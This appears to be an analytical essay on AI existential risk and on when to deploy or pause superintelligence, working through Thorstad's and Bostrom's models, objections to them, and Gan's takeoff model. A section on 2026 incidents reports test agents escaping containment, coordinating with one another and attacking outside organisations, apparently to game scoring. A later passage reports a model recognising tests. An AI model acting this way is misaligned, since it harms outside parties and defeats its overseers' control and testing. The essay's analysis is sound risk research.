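Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates that all natural risks together total about one in ten thousand per century. A colony on Mars would not hold out for long against a hostile superintelligence that already controlled the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but building them would take millennia.

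Some readers thought Thorstad had biased the model against a later drop in risk. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter observed that even a constant risk of 0.01 percent per century leaves practically no chance of surviving ten billion years. The commenter found this absurd, given how far engineers have reduced the failure rates of aircraft and rockets. Thorstad replied that humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk keeps falling at a fast exponential rate, and that people who expect this should say what would cause it.

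Another commenter argued that a later drop in risk should not be surprising. Humanity has lasted a long time, so the risk must have been low for most of its history. If it is high now, it could stay high or fall again, and neither looks much more likely in advance. Someone else replied that the risk might rise steadily or swing up and down, and that it was a mistake to guess its path without studying the technology behind it. That reply seems right whichever side one takes, since the dispute is about what technology will do.

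### Whether AI could end the danger itself

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the explanation that matters most to AI developers, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk. Once the first such system exists, either the catastrophe has happened, or the system is aligned and powerful enough to protect humanity from every other threat. The dangerous period would then last years or decades instead of centuries, which puts it in the first column of the table.

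Much of this follows from how McAleese defines his terms. He takes an aligned superintelligence to be harmless by definition and assumes that its intelligence would let it remove all other risks. The real question is whether anyone can build such a system and keep it that way. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, breaks a strong version of the view into 18 premises that it may need. Five of them concern what happens after someone has built aligned AI:

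- It can solve the other existential risks, including wars between great powers.
- It can stop any misaligned AI that somebody builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, through every update and every attempt to corrupt it.
- Nobody with bad intentions ever controls it.
- No danger exists that neither people nor their AI systems have thought of.

Rethink Priorities raises doubts about each of these. For example, preventing biological attacks might take more surveillance than people would tolerate. Developers might have to make AI less capable to keep it aligned, which would leave it less able to deal with other threats. AI could also speed up arms races, which would make war harder to prevent.

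Bernard considers it reasonable to give this strong version a low probability, perhaps below 1 percent. But the strong version also requires that the future be enormous and good, that animals and digital minds not suffer too much, and that value add up across all future lives. A company deciding how careful to be over the next five years doesn't need those premises, only a fair chance that the danger will be much lower once people know how to build advanced AI safely. Bernard's low figure does not rule that out.

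Even a modest chance that the risk will drop has a large effect in Thorstad's model. If there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 percent after this century and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent, the expected gain from the act in the example is about 20 centuries, compared with 0.1 if a drop is impossible. If the chance of a drop is one in a thousand, the expected gain is about 0.3 centuries, and two-thirds of that depends on an outcome that will almost certainly not occur. Bernard warns that a person who always follows such calculations, however small the probability, ends up staking everything on very unlikely outcomes. But relying on the calculation when the chance is 10 percent is ordinary prudence.

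The dangerous period could also end because the future becomes fixed, for better or worse. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that history has been so changeable partly because rulers die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. AI as capable as people could remove all these limits. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control over the army and police, store copies in many places, and consult the original whenever later versions might have drifted. Such a regime could last indefinitely. It might not even need to spy on its citizens if most of them were AI systems it had designed to be loyal.

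Forethought expects about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If that is right, people may have only a few years in which they can still influence the outcome, even if the risk of extinction never falls. A developer would then have reason to take special care during those years, both about whether its systems are safe and about who controls them. AI might also end the danger, which is a reason not to stop developing it permanently. A permanent ban would keep humanity exposed to every other risk and cause permanent stagnation.

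### The incidents of 2026

A temporary danger calls for special caution only once it has begun or is close. The clearest sign so far is that AI agents being tested have reached real systems outside the test. In the July attack on Hugging Face, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and took over one of OpenAI's own computing clusters before attacking outside services, according to the Institute for Progress. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the incident in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI and the safety group Redwood Research published reports on the same day.

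OpenAI's technical report says that the company recognised on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, had made the attack public four days earlier.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that it had set up wrongly. The incidents went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also reported incidents. The Institute for Progress describes both these and Anthropic's incidents as similar to OpenAI's but less complex.

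These events are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably contain their own agents, but weaker evidence that the agents want power. All the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic described were taking tests of hacking ability, and METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test would be scored. People stopped the agents, and Anthropic's cases began with human mistakes in setting up the tests. Still, an agent that attacks a company to do well on a test can cause the same damage as one that wants power, and a more capable agent might be harder to stop.

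The incidents cannot show whether the danger will pass. Early aircraft crashed because of faults that engineers learned to remove, but nuclear weapons have remained dangerous for as long as countries have kept them. The danger from containment failures could be temporary or lasting, depending on whether developers' control over their models improves faster than the models do.

### Whether AI is building AI in a self-sustaining loop

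The other sign of a dangerous stage would be AI that improves itself faster and faster. In 1964, the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see the early stages of such a loop in today's AI-assisted research, while others see people using ordinary tools in work they still direct. Researchers' heavy use of AI fits both views, so deciding between them requires evidence of how much of the work AI can do and whether this has sped up progress.

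AI research takes engineering skill to write the code for experiments and training runs, and judgement, or "research taste", to decide which experiments are worth running. The Institute for Progress finds strong growth in AI's engineering skill. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's models also clearly outperform people at speeding up AI model training, given the same amount of time.

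There is less evidence about judgement. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses and improved performance by 97 percent, against 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single project run by Anthropic. Anthropic also reports rapid gains over eight months on open-ended tasks that its technical staff work on, where nobody has specified the solution in advance.

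If these trends continue, most of the work could be automated fairly soon. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have named 2028 as a likely date for full automation, while a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more guarded, saying that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and "is not inevitable". It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026.

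Automating research does not necessarily make progress accelerate, because improvements tend to become harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research, that each improvement doubles the speed of research, and that the first one takes six months. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 4.5 months and the third about 3.4. In this model, all the improvements, however many there are, would arrive within 24 months of the start. In practice, something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would stop the process first. If each improvement instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 7.5 months and the third about 9.4, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

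Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) introduces a paper that uses simple models of how AI may speed up AI research to examine whether to expect an acceleration on top of five years of rapid growth. Measurements of progress so far disagree. Anthropic's tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but independent testing by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, as the Institute for Progress reports.

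Epoch's result deserves more weight than Anthropic's because Epoch was not testing its own product. But it covers only the period of partial automation, and a loop might begin to accelerate only once people no longer slow the work down. Fist and Khan list several reasons why it might not accelerate even then: computing power may run short, further research may bring smaller returns, and skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work.

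The evidence from 2026 therefore supports rapid automation much more strongly than a self-sustaining loop. The Institute for Progress reaches a similar judgement but still recommends preparing, because the possible harm is serious and many of the preparations would be useful anyway. In the worst case it considers, a jump in hacking ability like the one that came with Mythos could happen every week or even every day. Less human oversight would add to the danger. A fast loop would shorten the dangerous period, which raises the value of surviving it in Thorstad's formula, but it would also leave developers little time to find and fix faults.

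### The case that AI is a normal technology

Some researchers doubt that any special period is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also consider superintelligence, as it is usually described, incoherent.

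They mainly argue that a better AI method changes little until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because the test data included treatments that doctors order only once they suspect sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

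Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI tests favour what is easy to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but lawyers spend much of their time on judgement and strategy, which have no single correct answer. An AI system could therefore score well on a benchmark long before it changed a profession.

On this view, AI would bring accidents, misuse and inequality for as long as people use it, as other technologies do, so developers would not face a single dangerous period that they could get through and leave behind. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society resilient, so that it can withstand failures and recover from them, than restrain AI development. They want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, and they warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

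Epoch's finding fits this position well. AI has taken over much of the engineering at some laboratories, but independent testers have not measured a clear acceleration, much as electric motors spread through factories before output rose. The gap between ability and reliability has also persisted, and the incidents of 2026 are extreme examples of it. However, the figures on working hours are from 2024, before agents could do long tasks, so they are a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt agents that can.

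Slow adoption across the economy also offers less protection if the danger begins inside AI companies. These companies are the quickest to adopt their own products, and they don't have to wait for hospitals or courts to change their procedures. At Anthropic, AI's share of merged code rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80 percent just over a year later.

The incidents cast the most doubt on the essay's claim that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment rather than development. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from that claim that the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant to AI's effects. But OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had never bought or installed them. A government that regulated only the sale and use of AI would have had no rule against the attack.

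Resilience remains good policy under either view. The Institute for Progress, which takes the risk of rapid automation much more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, also recommends investment in cybersecurity and protection against disease. Companies can repair software within days or weeks of finding a flaw, so stronger defences may keep up with AI that is good at hacking. Defending against biological attacks is harder, because AI can already help design working viral genomes, while protective equipment and medical countermeasures take far longer to produce and distribute than software fixes. If AI makes attacks easier before those defences are ready, resilience alone will not be enough, and developers would have to hold back the dangerous ability until the defences exist.

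## Weigh the cost of delay against the chance of catastrophe

While we wait for safer AI, people go on dying of diseases that a more capable system might have cured. Whether the delay is justified depends partly on who counts. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the future people whom a catastrophe would prevent from existing. Nick Bostrom has worked out what each view implies about delay, and his answers differ by a factor of millions.

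### If future people count

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* starts with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, then humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling them.

But galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody can delay technology by more than years or decades. A delay therefore loses only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years, or one percent of that future. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who takes the impersonal view should put safety first whenever it conflicts with speed.

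The argument assumes that value adds up across lives, that later lives count nearly as much as present ones, and that the danger will fall once this period is over.

Bostrom added that someone who counts only existing people would reach a different conclusion. That person has a reason to want speed, because they must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age during a delay. He did the detailed calculation 23 years later.

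### Now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as its critics often do. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He thinks a superintelligence that does what people want could bring that change by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

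His simplest test compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07 percent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

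This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent.

The result depends on how much medicine extends life. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the limit falls to 33 percent. Doubt about the 1,400 years lowers the limit less than one might expect. If a successful launch has only a 10 percent chance of bringing such long lives, and people otherwise still get 40 years, the average is 176 years and the limit is 77 percent. Even a 1 percent chance gives a limit of about 25 percent, although launching at that risk would mean gambling everyone's life on something that will almost certainly not happen.

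### When another year stops being worth it

Developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk, so they do not have to choose between building advanced AI now and never building it. The following case is much simpler than Bostrom's models and only illustrates how the gains and losses balance.

Let the chance that a launch kills everyone start at P0 and fall at a rate of k a year, and let a share m of the people now alive die each year. The only thing that matters in this case is whether a living person gets to see a successful launch. After a delay of t years, the chance of that is

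e^(−mt) × (1 − P0·e^(−kt))

Call the current risk P. Over a short further wait, research improves the chance of success at a rate of k × P. Deaths reduce the number of people who would have benefited at a rate of m × (1 − P). Waiting pays as long as the first is larger than the second, which means until the risk has fallen to

m/(m + k)

The table uses m = 1 percent and P0 = 20 percent.

| Rate at which risk falls (k) | Risk at the best launch date | Best delay | Chance that a living person sees a successful launch |
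|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 20 percent | none | 80 percent |
| 5 percent | 16.7 percent | 3.6 years | 80.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.1 percent | 7.9 years | 84 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 percent | 4.6 years | 94 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 percent | 3 years | 96 percent |

The best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate, peaking at about eight years when k, the rate of progress, is between 11 and 12 percent. Below 4 percent, research is so slow that more people die each year than a year of research can be expected to save. At very high rates, researchers soon finish most of what they can do, so waiting longer gains little.

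Slow progress on safety is therefore a reason to launch a dangerous system sooner. This makes sense for people who would otherwise die waiting, but only if progress stays slow. If there is a fair chance of a breakthrough within five years, waiting may be better even though research is achieving little now.

Under the same formula, how long to wait depends heavily on the ethical view. On the impersonal view, individual deaths barely affect the total, and the main drawback of waiting is that some other disaster might destroy humanity in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year, m is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. With k at 10 percent, the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to 1 percent, which takes 30 years instead of 7.9.

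*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses essentially this rule. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk. This worried him because better safety techniques could then encourage a selfish developer to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

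### Bostrom's delays

Bostrom's first timing model works in nearly the same way, but it also counts the years people live before the launch and the risk of death that remains after it. He measures progress by the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety research removes. These are some of the delays that maximise the life expectancy of people alive today:

| Remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
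|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research makes no progress, the best policy is to launch immediately even if the risk of catastrophe is 95 percent, but never to launch if the risk is 99 percent.

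These delays end at levels of risk that most people would find alarming. According to Bostrom's formula, a developer whose research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year should launch once the chance of killing everyone falls to about 19 percent. If research removes half of it each year, the developer should launch at about 3 percent. In this model, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about five months, compared with ten million years in *Astronomical Waste*.

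The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are young and will die decades from now. For a delay of less than ten years, a death rate of about 1 percent is more accurate. With that rate in the formula, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year is 8.6 years instead of 8.1 months. So even a decision-maker who accepts the rest of the model would in some cases have reason to wait much longer than the delays in the table.

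### How people value later years

A year of life in the 30th century has so far counted as much as a year of life now. Economists often assume that people care less about benefits the later they come, and Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people can expect without superintelligence are worth about 18. If the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, the largest acceptable risk then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

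If life after the launch is twice as good as life today, the limit rises again, to about 72 percent. But no improvement in the quality of life makes it best to rush in every case, because a better future also makes it more important that the launch succeeds, and waiting can improve the odds. With a 3 percent discount rate and research that removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent, even if life after the launch would be infinitely good.

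Most people value extra years less when they already expect many, and Bostrom's last adjustment accounts for this. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. The next table adds his three adjustments one after another.

| Assumptions | Risk 20 percent, progress 10 percent a year | Risk 50 percent, progress 1 percent | Risk 50 percent, progress 10 percent | Risk 50 percent, progress 50 percent |
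|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3 percent discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The assumptions about value hardly matter when safety research is quick, but when it is slow they can change an immediate launch into a 29-year wait. A developer arguing about timing would therefore learn more from finding out how fast its safety research reduces the risk than from settling on a discount rate.

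The last adjustment is also quite mild. With the value Bostrom takes from health economics, a person would still accept a coin toss between instant death and slightly more than two and a half times their remaining life, measured in discounted, quality-adjusted years. Many people would surely refuse. Bostrom also tries other values, which lengthen some delays, but they all come from studies of ordinary medical choices, in which patients risk only their own lives.

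The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the simplified case above, suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should want to launch immediately. Someone who can expect to live another 60 years should want to wait about twelve and a half years, until the risk has fallen to 14 percent. Bostrom notes that people who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the launch should come sooner.

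### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects only moderate progress before superintelligence is technically possible, because researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once a system is ready, they can examine it directly and use it in their work, so he assumes a burst of progress that fades as they solve the easier problems. In one scenario, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years after that, and 2 percent from then on.

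If such a system were ready today with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the best pause in that scenario would be 1.3 years. The first 0.3 years would reduce the risk to about 14 percent, and the following year would reduce it to about 10.5 percent. After that, on Bostrom's assumptions, further research would reduce the risk too slowly to justify waiting, so the system would be launched with the remaining risk.

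Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who could make the technology arrive sooner. If it is due in five years and the risk is 20 percent, the best plan is to get it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years. If the risk is 80 percent, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2. He summarizes the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system, then slow down before deploying it widely.

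The advice to delay late rather than early fits Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause. The advice to hurry beforehand has less support, because it depends on the burst of progress, whose size Bostrom chose to illustrate his model. The model also assumes that the system itself poses no risk until launch, so researchers can study a finished superintelligence for a year without any danger that it escapes. But the attack on Hugging Face came from unreleased models. If a system is dangerous as soon as it exists, hurrying exposes people to the danger sooner, and they remain exposed during the pause.

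Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems are possible, for instance because weaker AI helps more people make biological weapons. Doubling the death rate shortens the best pauses slightly, while a medical breakthrough would lengthen them. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, no more people would die during a 50-year wait than now die in less than ten years. Some readers complained that he treats such a breakthrough as a side case instead of estimating how likely it is. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch acceptable.

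In another version, the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Researchers test the system repeatedly, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. Passing a test at those initial levels would lower the expected risk to about 20 percent, because the most dangerous systems nearly always fail. Under the best policy, the launch date depends on the test results. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and continues working on it if it keeps failing.

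This supports a conditional safety policy, but such a policy requires tests that a dangerous system cannot easily pass. If a model often recognises tests, as GPT-6 Astra did, a pass should change the estimated chance of catastrophe much less than a pass from a model that rarely recognises them.

### How a pause can backfire

All these calculations assume that somebody can choose the date, which nobody can. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. It may produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes with less oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress may be explosive when it ends, leaving society no chance to get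 used to the intermediate systems.

A temporary pause could also become permanent if officials kept renewing it. One reader argued that Bostrom's own model has this fault, since anyone who ran it again a year later, for the people alive then, would get the same delay. That would happen only if research had made no progress in that year. In the basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk falls to a certain level, and with steady progress that level stays the same from year to year. A pause that ends at a stated level of risk is therefore less likely to be renewed endlessly than one that officials review every year without a rule.

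The merits of a pause also depend on who makes it. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use part of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy, military control or permanent prohibition. An international ban with effective inspection could prevent secret military programmes, but if it outlived its purpose, development could not continue anywhere. He thinks the United States and China might manage a more limited pause if they were equally advanced in AI, such as suspending large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

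Most of these dangers are reasons to design a pause carefully, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. He also mentions possible benefits of calling for a pause, such as more money for safety research. So the list can't show that pauses do more harm than good on average.

### Objections to counting only life-years

The most striking objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when someone launches superintelligence. One reader pointed out that killing 97 percent of people for certain would then pass the first test if it gave the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, since 3 percent of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet to anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is even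 worse, because the 3 percent who survived the killing could rebuild.

Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The test shows only that life expectancy rises under certain assumptions, and his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery also gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some people object to.

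The reader answered that the same comparison works for the later models with a smaller risk, such as the one in ten that remains after the 1.3-year pause. This seems right. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing death is also a better defense for a bystander than for a developer, because the company that launches the system imposes the risk on everyone else.

Other critics accept that existing people should come first but deny that those people want only more years of good life. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter wrote that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but said that concern for parents favours an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He added that AI might help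 people understand the world better. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis, based on the impersonal view, that he has not written and may never write.

That is a large omission, because even a moderate concern for humanity's future changes the result. Another reader rebuilt the first timing model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch for purely selfish people after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent. People who give up a tenth of their life expectancy can wait almost 22 years, when the risk is about 16 percent. Near the best date, moving the launch by several years changes each person's life expectancy only slightly, so a modest concern for others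 is enough to justify a delay that greatly reduces the risk.

How much people care about future generations is disputed. A commenter who defended Bostrom pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. The critics cited nuclear waste and climate plans that extend many decades ahead. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, but people can care less about future people than about those alive now and still care whether humanity continues.

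The models also include no outcome worse than immediate death. Living under a permanent tyranny after a launch could be worse, and including that outcome would favour more caution. Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would favour less caution.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole analysis. He calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom say he was only working out one view's implications while readers take away a recommendation to hurry. He also thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and he can't support the paternalism of telling them that they misunderstand their own interests. He notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent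 before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone on Earth to agree, since that would amount to a ban.

Bostrom partly answered such complaints in the online discussion. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible combination of views, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. Patients normally make the final decision about surgery, but an analysis of the risks can still help them decide. He also writes in the paper that it does not support any particular policy.

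This defends the research better than it defends acting on it. *Astronomical Waste* had already considered both views, so Bostrom has not simply changed sides. But his comparison with surgery counts against a developer that wants to go ahead alone. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even when sure that an operation is in the patient's interest, and the developer would be acting on eight billion people without theirs. Those who will die during a delay have not agreed to it either, which is a good reason to let the public decide whether to go ahead or wait.

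### Growth, risk and the price of safety

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year. Jones found that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the planner should accept a much larger total risk.

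A similar example with invented numbers explains both results. Suppose that AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and that both the growth and the risk end when people stop using it. Suppose also that a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of well-being, and that each 10 percent rise in income adds 0.1 units, however rich people already are. A 1 percent risk of extinction is an expected loss of 1 percent of all well-being, which is 0.06 units at first. The risk is worth taking until well-being reaches 10 units, when the expected loss equals the 0.1 units gained from growth. That takes 40 years. By then incomes have grown about 45-fold, and the chance that humanity has died out is 33 percent.

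Now suppose the technology is the same, but the value of extra income falls faster as people get richer, so that well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is income as a multiple of today's. Well-being again starts at 6, but can never rise above 7. The planner should now stop after a little over four years, when incomes are about 50 percent higher and the chance of extinction has reached about 4 percent.

With the second kind of well-being, longer lives would justify more risk than greater wealth would. Even infinite wealth would justify a single risk of at most one in seven, because it would raise well-being only from 6 to 7. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy, which would justify a risk of up to 50 percent even if incomes didn't rise. The case for accepting large risks therefore depends much more on what AI will do for medicine than on what it will do for the economy. A company whose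 next model will mainly write software faster can't use the argument about 1,400-year lives to justify such risks.

Jones has also studied how much a society should spend on safety. In 2007, he and Robert Hall showed that as countries grow richer, extra consumption quickly loses value but extra years of life do not, so countries should spend a rising share of income on health. Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) extends this idea to dangerous technology. Safety is then a luxury good, and depending on how fast consumption loses value, a rich society may do best to slow its growth or redirect research towards saving lives.

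If, as in the illustration, a year of life is worth six years' income and a person has 40 years left, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth roughly 0.01 × 40 × 6, or 2.4 years' income. Spread over 20 years, that is about 12 percent of income a year, even for someone who cares nothing for future generations. Spending that removed only a tenth of the risk would still be worth about 1.2 percent of income a year. People who disagree about how long to wait can agree on this kind of spending, because it can make AI safer without delaying its benefits.

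## Estimate how much risk a slower pace removes

The delays Bostrom finds best range from zero to 29 years, largely because he considers very different rates of progress in safety research. Choosing among them requires estimating how much danger an extra month of research removes and how much the longer exposure adds.

Gan works out what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's example, a company cuts the share of its compute that it uses to build stronger models from 50 percent to 7.7 percent, so it reaches the same final model after 30 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe rises from 75 percent to about 80 percent, because each new model is as risky to create as before but stays in use longer. If the company instead has to do its research with AI models that are 21 months old, the chance rises to about 92 percent, because that rule slows progress most near the end,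 when the models in use are most dangerous.

### How the model works

Gan's model starts when AI can do all of a company's software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The stretch in between is called takeoff. Four quantities change from month to month:

- Compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company spends 50 percent of it on capability research (building stronger models), 45 percent on customers and 5 percent on safety research.
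- Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed. The models also help with the research, and with the same compute the final model makes it ten times as fast as the first one does.
- Safety knowledge, S, grows as researchers work, and it protects against every later model.
- The monthly hazard depends on capability, on how fast it is rising and on safety knowledge.

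The formula for the hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the monthly state risk from a model of capability F, and k(F) is the step risk of each further gain in capability. Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge, S, halves both risks.

At full speed, the company takes 15 months to get halfway up the scale and three more to cover the rest. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger lies in the upper half, so most of it comes in the last three months.

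The model caps the delay to any milestone at 12 months to represent the company's lead, but it doesn't include rivals. Gan covers races between companies and agreements between countries in separate papers. Gan stops counting risk when takeoff ends, assuming that a system still under human control by then could help align its successors.

### From 75 percent to 40 percent

"For the sake of example", the AI Futures Project supposes that outside assessors expect a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover from an 18-month takeoff at full speed, and about a 40 percent chance with a cap on each company's risk. Both numbers are the group's judgments, not measurements, and it says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

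To use these numbers, Gan converts them with the formula 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the takeoff. That gives a total of 1.386 for 75 percent and 0.511 for 40 percent. Gan then assumes that the lower figure describes a company that pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff, keeps its usual 5 percent of compute on safety, and afterwards develops its models exactly as it would have done. The safety yield that fits is 8.3 percent, meaning that each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The calculation has four steps:

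1. Twelve months of research multiply every later hazard by 0.356.
2. The total hazard of the development that follows falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
3. During the pause, people are exposed to the existing model. Its hazard starts at only 0.00235 a month, so the year adds just 0.018.
4. The new total is 0.511, which is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan chose the yield to produce that answer, so the calculation is not evidence that a pause would work this well. It shows only how productive safety research must be if the two judgments are right.

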